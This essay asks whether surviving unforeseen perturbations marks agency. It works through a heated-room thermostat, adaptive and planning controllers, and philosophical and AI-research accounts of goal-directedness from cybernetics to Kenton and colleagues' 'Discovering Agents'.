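# Fixed compensation and re-planning: whether surviving novel perturbations is a mark of agency

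## Correcting a disturbance and finding a new way to the target

Some systems reach the same end state from many starting points, even when something interferes on the way. A heated room returns to its set temperature after someone opens a window because the heating follows a rule that an engineer wrote beforehand. A driver who finds the usual road closed works out another way home. Many accounts of agency, the capacity of a system to act towards ends, include this kind of persistence. On the face of it, a system that survives more interference is more of an agent. A further proposal holds that the kind of interference also matters, and that reaching the target after a change nobody had prepared the system for is the stronger sign of agency. The question is whether novelty is the stronger sign, and how anyone could measure it.

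The rule in the heated room works by feedback, which Åström and Murray (2006) define in *Feedback Systems* as two or more systems influencing each other. Here, the heater changes the room's temperature, and the temperature changes what the heater does. A controller closes this loop by sensing a quantity, comparing the reading with a desired value, called the set-point, and acting to reduce the difference. Its control law is the formula that turns readings into actions. A disturbance is an outside influence, such as a cold night, that pushes the quantity off its set-point.

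Not every task requires feedback. *Feedback is central to agency*, an essay on the structure of agents, gives the example of a car that has to travel one precisely known route. An engineer can program every turn in advance. If there are other vehicles at unknown positions, however, the car's behaviour has to depend on its sensors.

A second essay, *The ground of optimization*, defines terms that apply to both rooms and cars. A perturbation is a change imposed on a system or its surroundings while the system is moving towards its target. The target set is the small set of states towards which the system tends, and the basin of attraction is the larger set of starting states from which it gets there. Moving billiard balls have no target set, because nudging one changes where the balls come to rest. Robustness has two measures: the number of different ways the system can be perturbed and still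 reach its target, and how large the perturbation can be in each of those ways. A self-driving car may still reach its destination after being moved elsewhere in the city, yet fail after a small change to critical code in its computer's memory.

### A heated room

Let T be the temperature of a room in degrees and T' its rate of change in degrees per hour. T_out is the temperature outside, and u is the output of the heater. Then

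T' = −0.1(T − T_out) + g·u

The first term is the hourly loss through the walls, a tenth of the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. The number g is how many degrees per hour one unit of output adds. At the start, g = 1 and T_out = 10. The heater is a heat pump, so a negative u draws heat out of the room.

The thermostat has a set-point of 20 degrees and follows the control law u = 0.9(20 − T), where 0.9 is the gain. Engineers call this kind of controller proportional because its output is proportional to the error, whereas an ordinary household thermostat only switches the heating on and off. Putting the control law into the first equation gives T' = 19 − T, so the room settles at 19.0 degrees, where an output of 0.9 exactly replaces the heat lost through the walls. It cannot settle at 20, because the output there would be zero while the walls still leaked heat. Åström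 and Murray describe the usual fix, integral action, which adds up the error over time and adjusts the output until no error is left. The proportional version shows the same things with shorter arithmetic.

Suppose someone opens a window, the room cools to 12 degrees, and they close the window. An hour later the temperature is 16.4 degrees, and after three hours it is 18.7. In this model every starting temperature leads back to 19, so the target set is a single point and the basin of attraction is the whole scale. This is fixed compensation, meaning correction by a rule set in advance for a given class of disturbances.

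An adaptive controller is a feedback controller that also adjusts its own parameters by a fixed rule while running. A thermostat becomes a simple adaptive controller if it also slowly raises its gain while the room is more than one degree below 20. *Feedback is central to agency* calls any system adaptive if its behaviour depends on its sensors, which includes ordinary thermostats, but control engineers use the word only for controllers that adjust their own parameters.

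A planner chooses actions by predicting their results with an internal representation called a world model. In the heated room, the world model could be the first equation together with a list of available actions. To hold 20 degrees when it is 10 outside, the planner calculates that the heater must replace a loss of one degree per hour, and sets u = 1. The room then settles at 20.0, provided that the model is right. Without monitoring, any error in the model would go uncorrected, so practical planners check what happens as they act. Lascarides, in *Planning and acting in the real world*, separates checking whether the next action is still feasible from checking whether the rest of the plan is. Re-planning means computing a new course of action when a check shows that the old one no longer leads to the target. As other possible responses to a failed check, *Model-Based AI planning and Execution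 Systems for Robotics* (2025) lists interrupting the current action and triggering a ready-made corrective action, which would be fixed compensation inside a planning machine.

Real machines often combine correction and re-planning, so the thermostat, the adaptive controller and the planner in the heated room are best read as pure cases. Åström and Murray describe Alice, a driverless van that the California Institute of Technology entered in a desert race in 2005. A planner chose the path from a map of how fast the van could cross the terrain. A separate controller compared the van's estimated position with its planned position and adjusted the steering, throttle and brakes accordingly.

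### Four changes to the room

Suppose the outside temperature falls from 10 to 0 and nothing else changes. The equation becomes T' = 18 − T, and under the thermostat the room settles at 18.0 degrees. That doubles the error, but the room stays warm and still returns to its balance point after a disturbance. The thermostat copes because each unit of heat has the same effect as before and the control law calls for more heat whenever the room is colder. The adaptive controller detects the two-degree shortfall, raises its gain to 1.9 and brings the room back to 19.0. A planner with an outside thermometer sets u = 2 and holds the room at 20. A planner that kept following its old plan without checking conditions would do far worse than the thermostat, because an output of 1 keeps the room only ten degrees above the outside air, so the room would fall to 10.

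*The heater weakens.* With the outside temperature back at 10, g drops to 0.5, perhaps because of a clogged filter, and the room cools to 18.2 degrees. Retuning is enough to repair this, since a gain of 1.8 makes up for the halved heater and restores exactly 19.0 degrees. An engineer could retune the thermostat by hand, and the adaptive controller reaches the same gain by its own rule. Feedback often tolerates such changes without retuning. In Åström and Murray's cruise control example, one unaltered control law (with integral action) brought a car to the desired speed in about five seconds whether the car weighed 1,000 or 3,000 kilograms.

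The weak heater causes a different problem for the planner, whose model still has g = 1. The planner predicts 20 degrees, but the room cools towards 15. It can tell from the failed prediction that something is wrong, but not what, because a healthy heater on a 5-degree day would also produce 15. If it has no outdoor thermometer, it can distinguish the two cases by doubling the output, which would raise the balance point by ten degrees with a healthy heater but only five with the weak one. Once the planner corrects g, its new plan is u = 2, and the room returns to 20.

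*The heater cools.* If an installer crosses two wires in the heat pump, a call for heat draws heat out, so g = −1. The equation becomes T' = 0.8T − 17. The room still has a balance point, at 21.25 degrees, but it is unstable, so any departure from it grows. Starting from 19 degrees, the temperature falls at first at 1.8 degrees per hour, reaching 16.2 after one hour and 10.1 after two. The colder the room gets, the harder the thermostat drives the pump, and the harder the pump cools. Feedback that used to shrink the error now enlarges it. A real pump has a maximum output, so the temperature would eventually stop falling. With a maximum of 2 units, it would settle at −10 degrees.

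The thermostat fails here at any positive gain, because it pushes the temperature the wrong way. Some accounts of agency cite exactly this failure as the reason the thermostat is not an agent. The adaptive controller makes matters worse by raising its gain, though *Funnel control* (2023) and *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback* (2025) describe adaptive laws that work without knowing the sign of g by trying both directions. The planner's old plan of u = 1 sends the room towards zero degrees, far from the prediction, and the only value of g that fits the readings is negative. If the model allows g to be negative, the planner sets u = −1 and the room recovers to 20. If the designer restricted g to positive numbers, on the assumption that a heater always adds heat, the planner has no plan that warms the room with the pump.

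*The heater is dead.* Here g = 0, so the room drifts towards the 10 degrees outside and reaches 13.3 after ten hours. The thermostat's commanded output and the adaptive controller's gain both climb, but neither has any effect because the equation multiplies the controller's output by zero. A door leads to another room, which stays at 25 degrees. If the open door lets heat through twice as readily as the outer walls do, the loss to the outside and the gain from the neighbouring room cancel at 20.0 degrees. The thermostat has one output, and no value of it opens the door. The planner can reach the target, but only if opening the door is among its actions and its model includes the warm room behind it.

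### What each change alters

The first change displaces a state. The air outside is colder, just as the air inside was after someone opened the window, but actions still have the same effects. The other three are mechanism changes, which alter how actions produce effects, and they differ in how much of the old control law remains usable. If the heater is weak, the law keeps its form but needs a different number. If the heater is reversed, the law's basic assumption that more output means more warmth is false. If the heater is dead, the action is useless, and reaching the target requires some other means.

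| Kind of change | In the room | Thermostat | Adaptive controller | Planner that monitors and corrects its model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced state | Colder outside | 18.0 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Changed parameter | Weaker heater | 18.2 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Changed mechanism, in the narrow sense | Heater cools | Runs away | Runs away, unless its law tries both directions | 20.0, if the model allows a negative g |
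| New means needed | Heater dead | Drifts to 10 | Drifts to 10 | 20.0, if the model includes the door |

The distinction between a changed parameter and a changed mechanism depends on the control law. In the equation for the room, both changes only alter g, one to 0.5 and the other to −1, and a physicist might see no difference in kind. But the control law relies on g being positive and is not very sensitive to its size. A designer who had not assumed a sign for g would have reason to count the reversed heater as a changed parameter.

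### How much a system survives, and whether anyone foresaw it

Robustness measures how many changes a system can handle, regardless of where that ability came from. Over these four changes, the planner scores highest, given a rich enough model, and the thermostat lowest. But an installer who has seen crossed wires and dead pumps before could add two instructions to an ordinary thermostat: if the room cools while the pump is running, reverse the sign of the output; if the pump has no effect at all, open the door. The thermostat would then handle all four changes, making it as robust as the planner over these four. It would still have no world model and calculate no consequences, because the installer worked them out beforehand.

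The proposal about novelty depends on this history. A perturbation is novel if its kind is absent from a stated history, such as the designer's specification or a learning system's training record. The reversed heater is not novel for the patched thermostat, because the installer's list includes it. It may be novel for the planner, if nobody who built the planner considered a heater that cools. Even then, the builders left the sign of g open and included the door in the list of actions, and how much foresight that amounts to is disputed.

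A large perturbation can also be less novel than a small one. An outside temperature of 30 degrees below zero is a very large perturbation, and under the original thermostat the room would settle at 15.0 degrees, but the engineer wrote the control law for cold weather. Crossing two wires alters the pump only slightly, yet it defeats the same thermostat completely. The frost would rank far above the crossed wires by size but below them by novelty, because the specification covers cold weather and doesn't mention crossed wires. Ranking perturbations by novelty therefore requires the specification as well as the temperature log.

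## The view that robustness is enough and novelty only adds more of it

An older tradition does not use the specification. It treats goal-directedness as a pattern in how a system behaves when disturbed, whatever its history. On this view, surviving an unforeseen change shows only that a system is robust over a wider range. A thermostat therefore differs only in degree from a driver who finds another way home.

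Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, studied objects through their inputs and outputs and ignored their internal structure. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The paper counts behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as heading for some final condition. This includes the behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo but not that of a clock, whose movement is orderly but has no final condition to reach.

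Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that depends on the remaining error, which includes the thermostat's. They treat prediction as a step beyond simple feedback and rank it by order. An amoeba follows a source without extrapolating its path. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must predict two paths, and shooting with a bow is of a higher order still. They suggest that other mammals may be limited to low orders, while humans can reach high ones. A rat and a person are therefore on the same scale, and their positions on it don't depend on whether anyone anticipated how the target would move.

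### The range inside the definition

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff made the range of circumstances explicit in his definition of directive correlation. Suppose one earlier event affects both a system's surroundings and its response. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings if, for each of a set of values the event could have taken, the two would still have combined to produce the goal. Tugby (2024) points out in *The property of goal-directedness* that this definition is counterfactual, since it concerns what would have happened in circumstances that may never arise. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby thought Sommerhoff's five-variable account of regulation was perhaps the most general available.

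In the heated room, the outside temperature affects how much heat escapes through the walls and, by cooling the room, changes the heater's output. With a gain of 0.9, the thermostat settles the room at 18 + 0.1·T_out degrees. If the goal is a room between 18 and 20 degrees, the thermostat reaches it at outside temperatures from 0 to 20 degrees. Raising the gain to 1.9 extends that range down to minus 20.

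The philosopher Ernest Nagel used the terms plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it can reach an outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It has persistence if, in Tugby's wording, it compensates for disturbances "within a certain range". A standard example, which *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) takes from Nagel, is the way the human body keeps the water content of blood at 90 per cent. The definition of persistence also includes a range, which can be wider or narrower.

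Nagel did set a lower limit. Following Sommerhoff, he required a condition called orthogonality, which excludes processes that result from simple physical law, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbed quantity and the compensating quantity must be able to vary independently, so that only the system's organization links them. A heater could produce any output at 16 degrees, and its control law determines which. But the marble's position and the shape of the bowl are enough to determine the force on it.

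Theorists in this tradition have a good reason for ignoring history. Tugby explains that they regard goal-directedness as a property of how a system is organized now, so a system that arose by accident could have it as fully as a designed one. Suppose a second thermostat, identical to the one an installer patched against crossed wires, came out of the factory that way by mistake. When their wires are crossed, both thermostats reverse their output and return their rooms to 19 degrees. An installer anticipated this fault only in the first, so a test of novelty would give the second more credit for the same behaviour by the same mechanism. That is hard to defend if agency is a property of the machine.

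### A square root, a ball and a tree

Alex Flint extended this approach in 2020 to anything that settles into a small set of states, including marbles. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from its basin of attraction towards its target set despite perturbations. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, so a house under construction and its builders form one system. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day.

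Besides robustness, Flint measures duality and retargetability. Duality is how far an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part being optimized. A robot moving a vase has high duality, and it may cope with many changes to the vase but few to itself. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target without stopping it from being an optimizing system. Changing a few of the robot's memory cells will make it move the vase to a different location, but no comparable change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

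Flint begins with a program that computes the square root of two. It stores an estimate x and works to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. At each step it replaces x with

x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the first step gives 1.004, and the estimate rises slowly to 1.414. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and the estimate still comes down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this.

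The basin excludes some numbers the computer can represent, although Flint takes it to include them all. Overwriting x with −1 leads to −1.414, the other root. Overwriting it with 30 gives about −78 at the next step and 1,800 at the one after, and the swings grow until the numbers are too large to store. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that chases a light and overshoots further at each turn. They compared it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Changing the first minus sign in the update rule to a plus, the program's equivalent of the crossed wires, sends an estimate of 1 down towards zero.

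A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, so it survives changes to its position and speed. It fails to reach the bottom if it is turned into a cube or a barrier blocks the slope. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone puts up a barrier, a sufficiently capable robot lifts the ball over it. Flint calls the system of ball, valley and robot more robust because it can absorb more kinds of perturbation, and he sees a continuous gradient between the two cases.

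Robustness comes in degrees. A ball with enough speed rolls over a low ridge unaided. A simple machine that pushes any stationary ball downhill would get it past a slightly higher ridge, and a robot with an arm could get it over a wall. Each addition lets the ball get past more obstacles, and no ridge height obviously marks the start of a new kind of system. Barandiaran and Rama likewise group correction with re-routing in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, where one requirement for genuine goal-directed behaviour is that a system either compensates for perturbations or uses alternative strategies.

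Trees best show how far such robustness can go without a plan. In *The ground of optimization*, the target set contains every arrangement of trunk, branches and leaves of a full-grown tree, and the basin includes every viable tree, down to a seed in the ground. A tree keeps growing after someone moves the soil, strips its leaves or cuts off a branch, and many trees sprout a new trunk after felling. Flint wrote in 2020 that no machine could recover from comparable dismemberment. Yet nobody has found a part of a tree that searches through possible courses of action, and a tree has almost no duality. Every cell carries a copy of the DNA, which does nothing without the cell's machinery and nutrients from the rest of the tree, so it is hard to single out the DNA as the part that controls the tree.

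It is hard to decide whether a chainsaw cut is a novel perturbation for an oak. Storms have broken trunks for as long as there have been trees, though not with a clean horizontal cut. Someone who measures only robustness does not have to decide, because the tree regrows whether or not the cut counts as novel.

Flint's gradient measures optimization, however. He places goal-directed agents in a smaller class, which includes a robot that moves a ball and excludes trees. Treating robustness as a measure of agency goes further than he does, and has the awkward result that an oak would count as more of an agent than most robots.

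### Beetles that cannot see the sky

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, treat agency itself as a matter of degree. They accept persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness and explain both by fields, their term for larger structures that surround and guide smaller ones. Their main example is a dung beetle, which takes its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. Guided by polarized light from the sky, the beetle keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. When Dacke and colleagues fitted beetles with headshields that blocked the view overhead, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

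Babcock and McShea argue that the beetle is so persistent because its guidance comes from outside it. A map wired into its brain would mislead it wherever the map and the ground differed, and a stored sequence of footsteps would fail the first time something knocked it off course. The light that guides the beetle is still there after a stumble. The experimenter's hand also supports the view that robustness is enough. Hands can hardly have been a regular obstacle in the evolution of dung beetles, yet the beetle crosses one as it would cross a stone, and it would be odd to credit it with more agency for crossing the hand.

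On this account, agency is direction by structures inside the system. A falling rock has almost none. A bacterium has some because it controls its own flagellum, and a beetle has more because it has many nested levels of control working in parallel. A hurricane has a little because its rotating winds direct the eye and eye wall within it. A beetle in a headshield wanders aimlessly, but Babcock and McShea conclude that it has more agency than it had without one, because all the control of its movement now lies inside its skin. They say the same of a bacterium with no food gradient to follow, which goes wherever its internal machinery takes it and eventually starves. They welcome this result because they think organisms do best with a moderate degree of agency.

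The headshield reduces the beetle's robustness and, on this account, raises its agency, so robustness and agency cannot be the same quantity. Babcock and McShea support the claim that agency comes in degrees and requires no test of novelty, but not the claim that robustness measures it. Their verdict that the shielded beetle has more agency is hard to accept if agency is the capacity to act towards ends, because the shielded beetle has lost the means of reaching its end. The experiment is still a problem for anyone who attributes robustness to the beetle alone, because much of the beetle's persistence came from the sky.

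### Measuring the basin

In a review posted beneath *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy objects that the phrase "despite perturbations" adds nothing to the definition. A basin is the set of states from which a system tends towards the target, so a system that is still inside its basin after a perturbation still tends towards the target. The definition therefore reduces to the ordinary concept of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, to which Kosoy would add learning to get agency.

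The objection is correct, but the view can accommodate it. Flint describes closed systems as wholes, so a barrier or a crossed wire is part of the state, just as the ball's position is. In the heated room, this means recording the heater's strength g alongside the temperature. When it is 10 degrees outside, the original thermostat brings the room to between 18 and 20 degrees from any starting temperature, provided that g is at least about 0.44. The weakened heater, at 0.5, lies inside this basin, while the dead heater, at 0, and the reversed one, at −1, lie outside. Displaced states and mechanism changes, whether foreseen or not, become moves in a single space. But the view now depends entirely on how large the basin is.

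Robustness is sometimes easy to compare. The thermostat with a gain of 1.9 copes with every outside temperature that the weaker one does, and more, so it is more robust to cold by any standard. The ball with the robot and the ball alone can't be compared this way. As Flint acknowledges, the robot brings new weaknesses, because a single flipped bit in its code can disable it, and a reversed sign can make it carry the ball to the highest point it can reach. Without the robot, the ball would roll to the bottom of the same valley. Each system survives something that the other does not, so calling one more robust requires a way to weigh barriers against flipped bits.

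Counting the dimensions along which a system is robust is not an adequate measure of robustness, because it can rank a thermostat above a planner. A planner that observes the heated room through a camera might lose track of everything when someone rearranges the furniture, but still work out what to do when the wires are crossed. The thermostat fails when the wires are crossed, but keeps working after the room gets a new sofa, a new rug, new curtains, fresh paint and a moved lamp. A simple count would favor the thermostat by five to one.

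Tugby's definition of a disturbance rules out this kind of padding. A disturbance is something that would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensating change. A new sofa does not cool the room, so the thermostat gets no credit for surviving it. But the definition does not settle how to count the disturbances that remain. Suppose there are four kinds: open windows, cold nights, weak heaters and crossed wires. A thermostat that survives the first three scores 75 per cent. If the room has five windows and each counts as a separate kind, there are eight kinds, and the same thermostat scores 88 per cent.

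Counting disturbances by how often they occur avoids arbitrary lists but gives almost no weight to the cases in dispute. If 999 of the next 1,000 disturbances are open windows, cold nights and weak heaters, and one is a pair of crossed wires, the thermostat scores 99.9 per cent and a planner that survives everything scores 100. Philosophers who study dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, face a similar problem. Tugby cites a proposal by Manley and Wasserman that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, but that proportion also depends on how one counts the cases. A defender cannot define the range as whatever the system survives either, because every system is perfectly robust by that standard. Tugby makes the related point that a definition becomes trivial if it excuses failures due to obstacles and counts anything that prevents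 the outcome as an obstacle.

Some failures should not count against robustness. Tugby describes a cat that is waiting at a mousehole when its owner offers it salmon, just as the mouse appears. The cat goes for the salmon and fails to catch the mouse. It can still chase mice, but its goal has changed. A robustness score has to distinguish a change of goal from a loss of ability, which requires some evidence of the goal beyond the outcome.

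### Novelty as one more dimension

Defenders of the view can reply that perturbations vary in novelty as well as in kind and size. A perturbation is more novel the less it resembles anything in the system's history. A robot that gets a ball past a type of barrier its builders never considered handles a more novel perturbation than a robot with a routine for that barrier, and is more robust for that reason. Surviving unforeseen perturbations would then still count toward agency, as a higher degree of robustness on the same continuous scale.

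Unlike the ball's position, the barrier's height and the value of g, which are physical facts about the closed system, the barrier's novelty depends on a record that may be kept outside that system. A defender who adds novelty as a dimension must also give up the claim that only present organization matters, which was the best reason for leaving novelty out.

Novelty is more useful as a weight. Those who hold this view have no agreed way of deciding how much each disturbance counts, but they could weight each one by its distance from a stated history. Crossed wires would then count for far more than another cold night, however often cold nights occur. Splitting the windows into five kinds would make little difference, because all five are familiar. Curtains in a completely new colour would still count for nothing, because they do not disturb the temperature. This weighting would rank systems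 much as a test of novelty does, and it would also give the accidental thermostat a higher score than its identical twin.

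## The view that an agent must cope with a world it was not fitted to

On this view, agency begins when a system changes how it acts because the world works differently. This differs from measuring agency by how much disturbance a system can absorb, even if unfamiliar disturbances count for more. William James (1918) illustrated this kind of change with iron filings and Romeo in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo's end is fixed and he can vary his path without limit to reach it, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents.

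James drew the same contrast between air bubbles and a frog, both of which rise through water towards the air. Under an upturned jar, the bubbles stay lodged beneath the glass, while the frog explores until it swims down and out under the rim. He took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means as the mark of mind. He was defining the subject matter of psychology, but the contrast recurs in later definitions of agency.

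Nineteenth-century physiologists used a harsher test: they altered the animal instead of its surroundings. If acid touches the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. After the experimenter amputates that foot, the stump moves uselessly, and then many frogs pause and wipe the knee with the left foot. Pflüger and Lewes argued that a mere mechanism would have kept moving the stump, just as one trigger of a double-barrelled shotgun cannot fire the other barrel. James reported this argument without endorsing it, and he also compared the frog's movements to those of a jumping jack. A second reflex that fires whenever the acid stays on the skin would also make the frog switch feet, and the frog would then resemble a thermostat whose installer added an instruction for crossed wires.

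### One world or a class of worlds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* in an October 2008 post of that name. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. A tiger corrects for many disturbances, following a man who runs or dodges and waiting beneath the tree he climbs. The man can still defeat it with poisoned meat, because poison is outside the domain in which a tiger can learn. A reader objected that people have their own poisoned meat, such as opaque mortgage-backed securities. Yudkowsky replied that a buyer can at least understand what the seller is doing and fight back.

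Yudkowsky did not expect any system to cope with everything. No-free-lunch theorems show that nothing can optimize in all possible universes, most of which are too disordered for any method to work. He also proposed dividing what a system achieves by the resources it uses, or by the amount of optimization that went into it beforehand. Dividing by resources lowers the score of evolution, which works across many domains but has to run millions of real trials. The patched thermostat scores lower when prior optimization is counted, because the installer did the work in advance.

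Vanessa Kosoy applied the idea to agency in her review of *The ground of optimization*, defining agency as optimization plus learning. An optimizing system may steer only one world towards an outcome, whereas an agent can steer any of a class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. She regards this as the basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. She wanted to separate dangers that need very different remedies. Bacteria optimize for infection, so a theory of dangerous optimizers that ignored learning would put pandemics in the same class as AI.

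The smallest class of this kind contains two rooms, one with a pump that heats (g = 1) and one with a pump that cools (g = −1). Suppose it is 10 degrees outside, both rooms start at 19, and a controller does not know which room it is in. No proportional thermostat can work in both rooms, because a positive gain fails where the pump cools, a negative gain fails where it heats, and a gain of zero lets both rooms drift down to 10.

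A controller can distinguish the rooms by running the pump at one unit for an hour, after which the normal room will be at 19.1 degrees and the reversed one at 17.2. It then keeps the output at 1 in the normal room or changes it to −1 in the reversed one, and either room approaches 20 degrees. The reversed room loses 1.8 degrees during the test but later regains them. But the patched thermostat achieves something similar with one instruction its installer wrote. Kosoy's formula excludes such devices only if the class of worlds is too wide for anyone to write an instruction for each.

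### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalized the view by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that links what the system observes to what it does. A firm would probably set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

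Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

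which is 0.70. Changing the ice or the position of the cheese changes the odds:

| Chance of moving as chosen (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Mouse chooses right | Mouse chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables, which take a value each time the mouse runs. Each has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variable is p for the position, q for the cheese and the mouse's policy for the choice.

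To find out whether one variable influences another, the experimenter changes the first, holds the rest fixed and watches the second. If q drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse switches from right to left, they draw an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's policy. Models of cause and effect usually have no arrows between mechanisms. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way whether the country is flat or mountainous. The mouse's policy, however, depends on the ice and on where the cheese tends to be, and the definition treats this dependence as agency.

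A missing response is harder to interpret. When p falls from 0.75 to 0.60, right is still the better choice, so even a perfectly adaptable mouse has no reason to change its behavior. An experimenter therefore has to find a change that makes a different policy better.

The mouse also has to be able to detect the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it back on the ice many times. A mechanism change applies to every run, so the mouse can learn about it from earlier runs, but it cannot adapt to an object-level change, such as a single push to the left, that affects only one run after learning has settled.

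A policy can respond to a change without serving any purpose, so an arrow into the policy is not enough to identify a decision. Suppose the smell of cheese on the left makes a mouse's legs twitch leftwards. Its behaviour changes with q, but would do so even if moving its legs got it nowhere. To detect this, the experimenter cuts the choice off from its effects, for example by making the mouse's position independent of where it tries to go. A mouse that was choosing where to go in order to get the cheese stops adapting to the cheese's position, since no choice now helps. The twitching mouse still responds to the smell as before, so its movement is not a decision.

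A second cut distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stands, it stops adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the diagram to cut, so Kenton and colleagues label it as what the mouse values for its own sake.

### The thermostat and its designers

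Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater has begun to cool the room. The thermostat's output changes as the room cools, but the rule linking temperature to output stays the same, so the thermostat has not adapted and is not an agent. If the designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and its design process together are therefore an agent.

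They treat machine learning the same way. Suppose training on the original ice produces a policy that always chooses right, and engineers then freeze it. The frozen policy finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time. Once the cheese is mostly on the left, the policy still chooses right and its success rate falls to 30 per cent. More training would produce a policy that chooses left and restore the rate to 70 per cent. The training process is therefore an agent, but the frozen policy in general is not.

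Under this definition, surviving a perturbation is evidence of agency only if the system adapts by changing its policy. The thermostat coped with the weakened heater, but its control law did not change, so this is not evidence of agency. The adaptive controller did change its policy by raising its gain, but it failed when the heater was reversed. Whether the definition counts it as an agent therefore depends on which fault the experimenter chooses. Adaptive controllers that try both directions pass the reversed-heater test too.

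The definition becomes very broad if it includes the creator. A carpenter would have made a hammer differently if nails were softer, so the hammer and carpenter together meet the definition, but that is no reason to credit the hammer with agency. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight that simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, later extended the point to biology in an online discussion. He wrote that a spinal reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects agency in evolution, much as the thermostat inherits agency from its designers.

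Everitt then suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agents in themselves and do not merely inherit agency from the evolution, design or training that made them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. An ant that fights to save its queen probably does not quite qualify. He described these thoughts as half-developed, but comparing a thermostat with a planner requires some such distinction, because the designers of both would have built them differently for a different world.

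Testing the machine alone also gives the same result for the patched thermostat and an identical one produced by a factory mistake. The test can distinguish them only if it includes how each came about, because the installer would have written a different patch for a different fault, while the factory would have made the same mistake whatever the fault.

### What counts as a policy

It is less clear what that shared verdict should be. If a thermostat's policy is the rule that currently links temperature to output, crossing the wires reverses that rule, so the patched thermostat has adapted. If its policy is everything the installer programmed, including the instruction to reverse, the thermostat has followed one policy throughout and has not adapted.

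Ryan Carey, a researcher who commented on the paper before publication, argued more generally that the definition works well on a diagram whose author has already divided the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables, but a physical system has no such labels. Someone has to decide what counts as a policy. An action cannot affect the policy that produced it, so someone also has to decide which of the things that shape the policy represent the system's influence on the world. Carey asked how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle must be before it counts as a representation. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

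Everitt answered that repeated runs naturally separate the object level from the mechanisms. Whatever varies from one run to the next is object-level, and whatever governs the pattern across runs is a mechanism. Roman Leventov, another critic, had already challenged this defence by pointing out that people can change their policy after a single event. A driver who hears once that a bridge has closed takes another route the same day, so an event within one run has changed the mechanism. Other drivers may anticipate this and choose their routes accordingly.

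Leventov's main objection was that although a programmer can set p to any value in a simulation, nobody can directly set the rule by which a real person's preferences respond to what they read. A researcher can only watch the responses and infer a rule. Leventov considered a mechanism a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can change it and it can be observed only through the variable it governs. Everitt defended the definition as mainly a conceptual aid, which requires only that the experiment be possible in principle. That is a more modest claim than the paper's, which is that its method can discover agents from empirical data. Leventov's objection has little force for a heat pump, which anyone can rewire, but much more for a person or an animal.

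The result also depends on which variables the diagram includes. If it leaves out the mouse's choice and records only the mouse's position, the method labels the position as the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept this and conclude that decisions and goals exist only relative to a choice of variables.

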